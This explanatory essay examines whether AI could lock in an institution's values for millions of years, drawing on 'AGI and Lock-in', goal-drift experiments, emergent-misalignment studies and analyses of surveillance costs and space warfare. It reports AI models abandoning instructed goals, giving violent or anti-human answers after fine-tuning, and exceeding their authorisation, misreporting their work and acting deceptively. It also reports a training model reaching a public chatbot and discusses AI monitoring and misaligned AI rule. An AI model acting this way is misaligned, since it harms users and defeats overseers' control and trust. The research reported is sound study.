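Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected to *AGI and Lock-in* by describing how AIs with a shared flaw could stray from a locked-in goal. He imagines a civilisation that has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but a widespread weakness in the civilisation's reasoning makes it persuasive, so the AIs start making something that nobody intended. The stated goal hasn't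 changed, and the AIs believe they are serving it better than ever. If the civilisation had instead locked in one particular design for producing pleasure, it might have been stuck with a bad design, and could still have fallen for a different bad argument about how to make more of it.

One extreme remedy in the paper is to forbid any reasoning that might plausibly change the institution's values, and so to stop progress in philosophy. Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter that reliably recognised such reasoning. Finnveden replied that the institution could be "unreasonably conservative" by giving most AIs narrow jobs, letting a few work on technology, and letting none do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy, though he said this seemed like a bad idea. Dai also questioned whether an institution could stop philosophy without stopping technology, since people often have to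 answer philosophical questions, such as whether to count digital copies as voters, to use a new technology safely.

In an even more extreme version, the institution would also halt technological and social progress. Its AIs would then meet few new situations and have little reason to learn, so drift would be easy to prevent. But if the institution halted progress too early, it could never leave Earth, which the ageing Sun will make uninhabitable in a few billion years. Dai thinks it matters less whether a lock-in is feasible than how much value it would sacrifice. If the only reliable method gave up 99% of what the future could be worth, few people who cared about the future would choose it, though a ruler who cared mainly about staying in control might.

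Resetting and testing AI systems in these ways may also be immoral. It would be a serious wrong to do this to human minds, and AI systems might have interests too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman leave open whether people could design AIs that such treatment wouldn't harm. They point out that unscrupulous founders are part of the danger, and that this moral concern wouldn't deter them.

### The alignment premise

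All of these remedies require an AGI that starts with the right goals. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this, and *AGI and Lock-in* says that people today know more about predicting and controlling other people than about controlling advanced AI. The paper counts an AI as aligned only if it is at least as good at pursuing the institution's goal as a very capable and highly motivated human. The AI may make mistakes, but it must never set out to undermine the institution.

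Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires only a relatively easy version of the alignment problem, which people could probably solve given enough time and investment. Roughly human-level AI seems to be enough, so the AIs wouldn't have to be smarter than people. They could also cost more or be less effective than unaligned AIs, because a dominant institution could ban the unaligned ones and then spend as much time and money as it liked on studying its own. Their values could differ slightly from the founders'. Someone who wanted their values to last might prefer one slightly imperfect handover to an AI over thousands of imperfect handovers from parents to children.

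The philosopher Michael Plant saw a tension between the idea that machine-run institutions could keep their goals unchanged and the view that alignment is likely to fail. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden replied that even the pessimists mostly think alignment is solvable in principle. He quoted Yudkowsky, who says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Yudkowsky worries that people will have to get it right the first time, without the textbook.

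That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the easy version depends heavily on having time. An institution can use slow and inefficient methods only if it is already dominant, or if all the leading powers have agreed to wait. Companies or countries racing to build AGI meet neither condition. They would have to solve something closer to the hard version first, or form a dominant coalition without relying on aligned AGI.

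If alignment failed, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the more likely result is that misaligned AI systems would end up ruling the world, not that human governments would keep rising and falling as before. They think people could avoid AI rule by agreeing not to build or use highly capable AI. A sceptic therefore can't show that the future will look like the past just by arguing that alignment will fail.

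The paper doesn't discuss whether misaligned AI rulers would lock in their values. If alignment is impossible, those rulers couldn't ensure that the AIs they built shared their goals either, and the world might keep changing without humans in charge. But the paper considers it much more likely that alignment is possible and people fail to solve it in time. In that case, the AI rulers might solve it later and lock in values that no human had chosen.

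### How confident the authors are

*AGI and Lock-in* expresses somewhat more confidence in its arguments about storage and protection from outside disruption, which seem "solid" to its authors, than in those about alignment and preventing drift. They know of no particular credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to.

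"AGI and Lock-in" expresses the most confidence about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely. According to the paper, preventing changes of values seems quite easy if the civilisation is willing to give up economic growth and new technology. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel, and so some technological progress, and would leave much more time for unforeseen physical events and encounters with aliens. Leaving aliens aside, the paper still considers a trillion-year stable society more likely than not to be possible. It presents the weaker claim, that the probability is at least 20%, as fairly robust.

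Keeping an institution's goals unchanged for trillions of years is much harder than keeping them unchanged for millions. If an institution with a constant yearly risk of drift has an even chance of lasting a million years, its chance of lasting a billion is one half to the thousandth power, which is practically zero. To last a trillion years, it would have to keep reducing its risk or have almost none to begin with. The argument that this century is uniquely pivotal requires stability for only millions of years, which is easier to defend.

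### Would reflection undo the lock-in?

An institution that keeps thinking about its goals may discover that they conflict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention one that wants to keep power, obey the wishes of its human population, and avoid interfering with people's beliefs or with the technologies that influence those beliefs. If a new technology leads the population to want a different government, the institution can't satisfy all its goals, and a fresh copy of the original mind may not know which to give up.

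The authors reply that even incoherent values could remain stable if the institution prevented anyone from doing the philosophy that would expose the incoherence. It could pick a tolerable compromise and use simple AI systems to recognise and avoid arguments that had caused trouble before. But the institution in their example couldn't do this consistently, because suppressing the new technology, or the ideas it spreads, would break its promise not to interfere. Avoiding difficult questions works only for institutions whose goals allow it, as a theocracy's might. A government devoted to free inquiry would have to give up part of what it was trying to preserve.

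Reflection might also lead very different institutions to the same values. The paper says this could happen if some form of moral realism is true, so that there are moral facts for careful thinkers to discover. It could also happen through evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents who reason alike in distant parts of the universe should act on a compromise between their values, because each one's choice is evidence of what the others will do. In either case, the paper concedes, philosophically ambitious institutions could not stabilise many different sets of values. Only institutions that refused to ask certain questions could do so, and the paper expresses the hope that these wouldn't be very common.

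Convergence of this kind would make the starting point matter less, though it wouldn't make the future unstable. Suppose any of ten groups could end up in charge of the world, and nine of them would reflect until they reached the same conclusions. It would then make no lasting difference which of the nine won. People alive beforehand could still do something enormously important, but only by keeping the tenth group out of power or persuading it to keep reflecting. If all ten would converge, the outcome would have been nearly certain from the start, so by the paper's definition nothing would have been locked in.

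Nobody knows whether reflection would converge. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden guesses that competent civilisations trying to get things right would probably succeed, at least where there is a right answer. He is more pessimistic about those that feel strongly attached to their current views. These civilisations are also the most willing to use the harshest measures to prevent drift, so the case that lock-in is feasible is strongest for values that their holders don't want to examine.

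## What do today's AI systems show about holding values fixed?

To preserve its values through AI, an institution would need to give a mind the intended goals, copy it exactly, and let it learn without changing those goals. Developers try to design lasting values into their models, with mixed results. They can already copy a model exactly, but nobody has shown that a model can keep learning indefinitely and retain its values.

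The evidence comes from language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text and can carry out tasks when connected to other software. None of the models in these experiments was an AGI, and nobody built them to stay the same for centuries.

### Exact copies, varying answers

Today's language models can be stored exactly. A model's weights, a file of numbers, hold what it has learned, and anyone with the file can copy it bit for bit. They can also return to the original after an experiment alters a copy.

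Copies of the same model file can answer the same question differently, because models usually generate text partly at random. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares the answers of 42 models to 30 questions, each in several wordings, with 20 answers to each wording. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity score of 0.821, and answers to different wordings 0.781, so rewording a question changed the answers only slightly more than repeating it did. But the score measures overall meaning, and two long answers can score as very similar while recommending opposite things. An institution could switch off the randomness, but it couldn't control how every future question is worded.

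### Drift during a long task

An AI agent can depart from its goal during a long task even though its weights never change. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this goal drift in *Technical Report* by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, they told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Every stock served one goal at the expense of the other. The model then received news articles and emails that pressed it towards the opposite goal, but none contained an order to switch.

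Newer models mostly pass this test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran it on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scored drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/B

where A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that oppose it, and B is the total budget. The score is 0 if all the money is in the right stocks and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones. Over 30 steps of pressure to abandon the profit goal, every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at practically zero.

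The four models that Arike and colleagues tested a year earlier had done much worse. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, their drift scores, which compared each run with one without pressure, ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also did well on a harder test, in which it had to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then switch back. Although it sometimes failed to sell stocks left over from the earlier phase, its purchases never drifted in 240 runs. That is a good record for an assistant, but it is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 80. An AI that failed that often would almost certainly fail at least once in a thousand such tasks.

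Menon and colleagues also got newer models to fail by giving each one the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and letting it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually recognised the right goal but often failed to pursue it fully. GPT-5.1 was the only model that recovered consistently across the stock-trading tests. In a second setting, where the models set the order of patients in an emergency room, most of them recovered well.

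This is a partial test of MacAskill's idea of consulting a fresh copy of a stored mind. The new models' weights were intact, yet reading a faulty record was enough to make several of them go wrong. The test was harsher than a consultation would be, since the models had to continue the record as if it were their own work. An institution could instead write a careful briefing for the fresh copy, though it might have only earlier AIs' records to draw on.

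To find out why models drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the earlier part of a run with one token (a word fragment) repeated to the same length. Drift mostly stayed low, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. They think models tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour they see in the text, though they call this evidence only suggestive. If they are right, a reset would remove this kind of drift completely, because it exists only in the text the model is reading.

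Both teams tested choices between two goals, where the right action was fairly clear. Menon and colleagues ran each experiment only ten times in the fund setting and five times in the emergency room setting. Neither team tested goals acquired in training, which may be more stable than goals given in a prompt.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, provide some evidence that how well an AI agent keeps to an instructed value can depend on which value it is. They gave three coding agents twelve consecutive programming tasks, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code argued for the other value. GPT-5 mini at first obeyed the instruction to favour speed, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. When the instruction favoured security and the comments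 argued for speed, it hardly drifted. It also went from almost never violating its instructions to nearly always doing so when comments urged it to protect users' privacy against those instructions.

Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes abandoned an instruction to protect privacy when comments argued that full records would be more useful. The experiments cover only three pairs of values, in small and somewhat contrived programs. Still, they suggest that anyone who wants an AI to keep a value under pressure should train the AI to hold it, not just write it in the instructions. According to Saebo and colleagues, earlier work found that models share a core of values but follow it inconsistently across contexts.

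### When training changes more than intended

Values in the weights can still change if the weights do. Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with bad advice, rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and even examples of unusual aesthetic preferences.

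*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. But according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently, and larger models tended to be affected more severely (a correlation of 0.67). In most cases, stopping the training early avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of the gain on the intended task, because the models learned the task before they became misaligned.

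Such rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Many studies have used fewer than fifty questions, with another AI judging the answers. Domingues and colleagues instead tested eight models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They excluded questions on the subject of a model's training data, so that a model trained to give bad medical advice wouldn't count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers, and these showed almost no effect. Models with the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. The team ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so it can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

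It isn't clear how lasting the damage is, either. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on the lengths of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear.

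Finnveden's easy case for preserving goals was an AI that kept them in a file separate from everything it learned. Today's models evidently don't work like that, since training them on code can change what they say about killing people. But there are signs that the original values remain recoverable. The Llama experiment took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the original model and used it to steer the altered one. This raised honesty above its original level, but at best it reduced misaligned answers only from 40.7% to 20.8%. Resetting the model would undo the damage completely, but it would also erase what the model had learned.

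An institution could avoid training its AIs on insecure code, but it would be harder to keep them from learning from experience. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents that started out aligned and moved towards unaligned behaviour as they adapted to the results of their own actions. This happened when breaking the rules repeatedly brought high rewards and when agents imitated others that had broken them. Current training methods gave only limited protection. The researchers built these situations to study the effect, so the result doesn't show that every learning agent will do the same. But an institution that let its AIs learn for centuries would have to make sure they were never rewarded for breaking its rules.

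### Attempts to design lasting values

Developers already choose their models' values to some extent. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) maps the values expressed by models in three families: GPT, Qwen and Llama. The values cluster more tightly in later versions of each family, with the largest change between GPT-2 and GPT-5. Training a raw model to be an assistant also tightens the cluster and moves its centre, in a direction that differs between models. A tight cluster means that one version answers consistently, but the next version may still have different values, and the developer may want it to.

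Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty system prompt and let them rewrite it, test the result in conversations, and either continue or stop. Across 54 runs, the models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity. Both Claude models stopped in every run. GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its runs, and one of them reached 101 versions. At each step about 30% of the words in its prompt were new, but many of the changes only swapped one adjective for another, even though the model described them as major advances.

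These values lasted through a hundred revisions, but the same model, with unchanged weights, rewrote the prompt each time, so it may have put back what it was trained to say. Stroganov also measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. Perfect copying also doesn't help people who have lost access to the original model. One later check had to leave out Gemini-3 Pro because the base model became unavailable within about a year of its release.

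OpenAI's experience in September 2026 shows how hard it is to carry intended behaviour over to a new version. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking, gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor.

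The new model was also better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate what caused the regression. It had already paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after a different model, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot during training on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

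OpenAI detected the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, as the testing remedies in *AGI and Lock-in* require. But staying within one's authority is a basic requirement for an AI guard or official, and OpenAI, a leading developer, couldn't yet reliably instil it in a model that was good at its job. OpenAI was working in a competitive industry, though, so its difficulties are better evidence of what would happen in a race to AGI than of what a dominant institution could do with unlimited time.

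Holding values fixed is probably easier in systems built to be stable than the drift experiments suggest. Companies want assistants that adapt to each user, whereas an institution could make an AI guard as rigid as it liked. The results on training are more worrying, because any AI that does research or engineering has to learn, and larger models seem more prone to emergent misalignment. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show much about whether values would stay fixed for a thousand years, let alone a million. Menon and colleagues also point out that an agent able to resist drift could hold on to a deceptive goal or resist correction.

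### When people and models learn from each other

Even a model that nobody designed to preserve values might make a population's views harder to change. Language models learn from people, people take advice from the models, and developers train new models on what those people then say. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could entrench false beliefs. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean the irreversible entrenchment of a belief in a population, regardless of who holds power.

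In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. In every round each user makes a noisy measurement and combines all their measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI forms its estimate in the same way from the users' estimates. It gives each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. The users treat the AI as an independent source, although it has learned from them, so their own evidence comes back to them and they count it again. The group becomes locked in to a false estimate if

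(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.2. The left side is then 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so old evidence counts four times as much after each trip around the loop, while new measurements add only the same amount each time. Early errors soon outweigh anything the users later discover. If both weights are 0.05, the left side is 0.25, so old evidence fades and the group converges on the truth.

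Above the threshold, the probability of settling on exactly the right answer is zero, but the theorem doesn't specify how far off the group will be. The result also depends on users never noticing that they are hearing their own opinions. Fact-checking, or AI abilities that don't come from human data, could weaken the loop, and Qiu and colleagues leave open by how much. If values did become fixed this way, the outcome would depend partly on random early errors. That would make the early period pivotal, though few people at the time could have known which way to try to shift values.

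The team also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and had them consult an "authority" that in fact summarised their own views. The topics came from an online debating forum and included population decline and the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. After 200 rounds, initially divided opinions had clustered near one extreme. The simulated people were told how far to trust the authority, and they never received new evidence from the world, which might have changed their minds.

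Qiu and colleagues studied real users' conversations in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users.

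They then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. They also followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who each user was. All six of their measures pointed to a loss of diversity after a switch, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred and describe the evidence as preliminary.

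The range of concepts in people's messages to a chatbot can narrow without their values narrowing. People may have learned which tasks the model was good at, or taken their other questions elsewhere. To show that a loss of diversity was permanent, researchers would need to see it persist through new evidence, new models and new generations of users, and a year of conversations is far too short for that.

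## Could such an institution survive rivals, revolt and disaster?

An institution could keep its goals perfectly and still lose a war, be overthrown by its own subjects or perish in a disaster. In addressing these dangers, *AGI and Lock-in* assumes only that at some point an institution has uncontested military and economic power and aims to keep it. This dominant institution could be a world government, a single country, an alliance or even a company. The paper concludes that it probably could keep its power until it met aliens or ran out of usable resources.

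The assumption simplifies the problem, because a dominant institution has no equal that could conquer it, or overtake it while it spends resources on tests and backups. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use it to show that lasting stability is feasible in at least one situation. They suspect that the world's values might also stabilize with less effort, once people no longer die of old age, technology has stopped changing, and anyone can cheaply build equally capable AI for any goal.

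### Natural disasters

A dominant institution could keep copies of its AIs, records and equipment all over the Earth, so only a worldwide disaster could destroy it. Such disasters are rare. Ord's estimate, which *AGI and Lock-in* cites, is that natural existential risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of surviving for T centuries would be

(1 − 1/10,000)^T

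With a 1 in 10,000 risk of ending each century, the institution would last a million years on average, and its chance of lasting at least that long would be about 37%. Its chance of lasting ten million years would be about 1 in 22,000. An institution as fragile as humanity therefore probably couldn't lock anything in for many millions of years. To have a 90% chance of lasting ten million years, it would have to reduce the risk to about 1 in 950,000 per century, which is 95 times lower.

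Machines could plausibly keep the institution running through a natural disaster. Such disasters threaten humanity as a whole mainly by throwing up enough dust to block out the Sun for a few years, which would ruin harvests everywhere. Machines don't need food, and an institution that had prepared could run them on nuclear power or stored fuel until the dust cleared.

But Ord's figure is for humanity, so it may leave out disasters that people would survive but computers might not. An extreme solar storm, for example, could damage electrical grids across much of the world. Shielded spare machines would help, but the institution would also have to protect the mines and factories needed to make new ones, because even a perfectly stored mind needs a computer to run it.

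### Revolt against a regime that needs nobody

A regime whose soldiers, police and officials were all aligned AI systems would have no human supporters for plotters to win over. Strikes would also pose little threat, since the regime wouldn't need human labour. Rebels would have to defeat it outright, but a dominant institution could build enough loyal AIs to far outnumber all humans and disloyal AIs.

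The remaining danger is that somebody will change what the AIs are loyal to. If they obey a dictator, anyone who can forge his orders or retrain them can take over without persuading any soldiers. Plotters in the past often needed help from many people, any of whom might have betrayed them, but with AIs one engineer with the right access might be enough. The constitution-enforcing AIs in MacAskill's example would prevent anyone from building military or police AIs that weren't loyal to the constitution. That would protect the regime from the engineer, but only if the dictator gave up his own power to change the AIs' orders, which many dictators wouldn't do.

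Even a few people without inside help might do enormous damage with an engineered disease. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the institution would therefore watch people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength, or settling parts of space outside its control. It might also have to suppress other technologies. For instance, if it relied on AIs that were very stable but not very capable, it would have to stop anyone from building more capable ones.

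### The cost of watching everyone

Whether an institution could afford this depends on the price of computing. In 2022, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman put the price of roughly as much computing as a human brain does at about $10 an hour, which would rent eight A100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. One AI monitor for each of eight billion people, running day and night, would then cost

$10 × 24 × 365 × 8 billion ≈ $700 trillion a year

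This was about seven times the output of the entire world economy.

The sum looks similar at today's prices. According to *H100 GPU Cloud*, a price guide from a company that sells computing, Nvidia's later H100 chip trains AI about three times as fast as an A100. If it were also three times as fast at monitoring, each monitor would need about 2.7 H100s. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* lists an H100 at $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract in March 2026. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) cites a market median of about $3.39, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists prepaid blocks of time from Amazon at $5.97.

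| Price used | Cost of one monitor per hour | Cost of eight billion monitors per year |
|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s at $10, 2022 (*AGI and Lock-in*) | $10.00 | $700 trillion |
| H100 at $2.35, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $6.27 | $440 trillion |
| H100 at $3.39, market median (Narahari) | $9.04 | $630 trillion |
| H100 at $5.97, Amazon (IntuitionLabs) | $15.92 | $1,100 trillion |

These prices are for different kinds of contract, so they don't show a clear trend. They depend on demand as well as technology. SemiAnalysis reports that the one-year price rose by almost 40% in the five months to March 2026 because AI companies were competing for chips. A dominant institution could make its own chips and not depend on the market.

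If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the cost would fall to $700 billion a year, less than 1% of what the world now produces. On the most favourable figures in the table, the price fell by 37% in about four years. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take about 60 years, though AGI might speed this up a lot. A 60-year delay would hardly matter to an institution meant to last for millions of years, except that it would probably be most vulnerable then.

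The institution could also watch people less closely. One monitor for every hundred people would have cost $7 trillion a year even at the 2022 price, and simpler software could pick out the few people who needed more attention. If most of the population were AIs, the price of chips would hardly matter, because the monitors would run on the same hardware as the population. If every AI had a full-time monitor as complex as itself, monitoring would use half of all computing. Checking each AI 1% of the time would reduce that to about 1%.

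These sums show the cost of watching people, but not how often the monitors would miss something. Over a million years, even a tiny chance of overlooking a serious plot would add up.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

If several powers have AGI and none is dominant, each has to worry that another will get ahead. Promises don't solve this, because a country that later becomes stronger can break them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rivals could solve it by agreeing on a compromise, building AI systems with the goal of upholding it, and giving them enough military power to enforce it. MacAskill thinks rivals would probably want some such treaties, because they would avoid the losses of war and economic conflict.

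Suppose two countries agree to share the resources of the solar system equally, and one of them later invents a much better weapon. An ordinary treaty wouldn't stop it from taking the other's half. If AIs enforced the treaty, the country's own army would refuse to attack, so the treaty would hold unless the country had secretly built a second army that wasn't loyal to the treaty. Each side would therefore have to inspect the other's military AIs, and every factory that could make more of them, for as long as the treaty was supposed to last. A country that expected to win the race to AGI might also see no reason to sign.

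If the treaty worked, one could debate whether the world still had two independent powers, since the same rules would govern all its weapons, much as in Bostrom's singleton. Such a treaty could be almost as stable as a hegemon (a single dominant power), but it would probably lock in less, because an agreement about borders and weapons leaves each country free to change its views on everything else. MacAskill points out that a country could also fix its own values with an AI-enforced constitution. Those values would then last as long as the country kept its share of world power.

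### Could the first settlers of space keep what they took?

A country could keep its share without any treaty if attacking it were hopeless. Defence has sometimes had the advantage, as in the age of castles and the trench warfare of the First World War, but new weapons always ended that advantage. MacAskill says that for a balance of power to last, defence would have to stay ahead until technological maturity and still be ahead then. After that, nobody would invent anything to upset the balance.

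MacAskill thinks this might happen if people settle space widely. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, their first owners could hold them indefinitely. Nearly all of them would go to the groups that were most powerful when settlement began if the first to arrive could claim them, or to the richest if they were auctioned. Owners might later trade or give away some systems, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first one. Settlement could also begin soon after AGI. He estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

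The case that defenders would win rests entirely on reasoning from known physics. Wiblin's piece for 80,000 Hours presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light years apart, each with the best technology that physics allows. The attacker could fire lasers that would destroy a planet in microseconds without warning. But it would see its targets where they were 2.5 million years ago, and its beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. So it could hit stars and planets, whose movements are predictable, but not habitats that changed course at random.

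Projectiles could steer towards a moving habitat, but they travel more slowly than light. At 90% of light speed, a defender who saw the launch would have more than a quarter of a million years to prepare. Pushing the projectile slightly off course would be enough, and would take far less energy than launching it did. An invading fleet would have to slow down on arrival, which would reveal its position for thousands of years. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

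MacAskill's scenario, however, concerns star systems, which can be very close together. Wiblin says that the defender's advantage grows with distance, so it must be weakest between neighbours. An enemy only four light years away has lasers that rely on information eight years out of date, rather than five million, and a projectile at 90% of light speed gives at most about five months' warning. The defender in Wiblin's account also survives by abandoning fixed positions, taking the hydrogen out of its stars and scattering it among billions of moving habitats. A new colony wouldn't have had time to do this. The analysis therefore gives some reason to think a civilisation could defend a galaxy against outsiders, but much less reason to think that groups within the galaxy could defend their stars against one another.

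The essay *Colder Wars* argues that war in space favours whoever strikes first. An attacker could accelerate an asteroid or a small moon towards an inhabited planet from any direction, and blacken it with soot to make it hard to see. The essay says that breaking it up wouldn't help, because a billion tons of ice at half the speed of light is just as deadly in pieces, but this is true only if the defender acts late. Fragments pushed sideways at 100 metres per second a year before impact would miss the planet by about 250 Earth diameters. But the defender would have to find and reach the object while it was still half a light year away.

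*Colder Wars* also questions whether the threat of retaliation would keep the peace. After a nuclear explosion, investigators can usually trace the bomb to the country that made it. An asteroid from the victim's own solar system wouldn't identify the attacker, who might also steal one from a third party so that the victim retaliates against the wrong target. The essay acknowledges that defenders have some advantages. For example, a planet can carry more armour and bigger lasers than any ship, and it isn't clear whether a planet or a guided asteroid would win. Much of the disagreement with Wiblin arises because *Colder Wars* assumes that the defenders live on a planet, whereas Wiblin's have left theirs.

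People would start to settle space from Earth, where conditions are worst for defenders. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* argues that recent advances in weapons, in moving and supplying spacecraft, and in tracking objects already favour attackers in space. A balance of power might collapse before anybody reached another star. In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one reader suggests that the first power to start building a Dyson swarm, a huge array of solar collectors around the Sun, would have a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Cautious powers might not enter this race. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a self-described quick draft, points out that the governments and armies in charge of defensive AI might oppose settling space or have no mandate to do it.

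Some weapons might make it useless to defend territory. Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that most of the dangers that could destroy a whole galaxy either spread by themselves or have unlimited range. If so, one reckless settlement could endanger all the others. Nobody knows whether the most extreme of these weapons are possible, but if they are, leaving star systems independent would be very dangerous, and those systems would have a strong reason to accept a common authority.

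### Aliens, unknown physics and cyberattack

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard aliens as the most likely thing to upset a lock-in that has lasted for billions of years. An alien civilisation could already be stronger than the institution when they met, and the institution couldn't have kept it under surveillance. The outcome would depend on the same balance between attack and defence. But the paper cites models in which humanity's descendants probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to alien life, so aliens are unlikely to disrupt a lock-in during the next few million years. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach. An institution that ruled those galaxies by then would never meet outsiders again.

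The limits that physics places on such an institution are harder to assess. The universe is about 13 billion years old, and people have studied it scientifically for only a few hundred years, so predictions about the next trillion years deserve little confidence. Standard cosmology doesn't predict any event that would suddenly destroy everything, but usable energy will eventually run out. Neither sudden destruction nor a lack of usable energy seems likely to matter within a few million years.

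Cyberattacks could matter much sooner. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that they might threaten a highly centralised world. An attacker who found a flaw in software shared by every copy of an AI could corrupt them all, however far apart they were. The institution could run several designs so that no single flaw affected every copy, but these might interpret its goals differently, which would bring back some of the conflict that copying was meant to prevent. The risk would also be lower because a dominant institution has no rival state to fund such an attack, although one of its own AIs might still attempt it.

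### Is lock-in as secure without a hegemon?

An institution with rivals would fall behind if it used the slow, resource-intensive methods of preventing drift that are available to a hegemon. It could safely use them only if a treaty or a strong advantage for defenders protected it, or if technology had matured and rivals had no further advances to make. Until then, competition would force it to let its AIs learn and to adopt new designs, which are the main ways its values could change.

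Having more powers also means more chances that one will collapse. Suppose ten powers with fixed values share the world, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of collapsing. The chance that all ten last a million years is about 37%, compared with about 90% for a single hegemon with the same risk. But a hegemon's collapse could end the lock-in everywhere, while the collapse of one of the ten powers would leave the other nine in place. If one of the nine took over the territory, the lock-in would continue, since everyone in power would still hold values from the same narrow set. It would end if a power with new values arose in the territory and kept it.

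A defensive advantage would help that new power survive, and it would also make it harder for a hegemon that spread to other stars to keep control of its colonies. Messages between even neighbouring stars take years, so each colony would need its own AIs to interpret the founders' goals. If a colony's values drifted and attack was hopeless, the centre could never retake it. The hegemon would therefore have to make sure, before each colony left, that its values would not drift, or else allow no colonies at all.

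Lock-in without a hegemon therefore looks much less secure while everyone lives on or near Earth and technology is still changing. It might become as secure as lock-in under a hegemon once many groups with fixed values have spread far apart, but only if defence is as strong between neighbouring stars as it seems to be between galaxies.

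## Would lock-in actually happen if it became possible?

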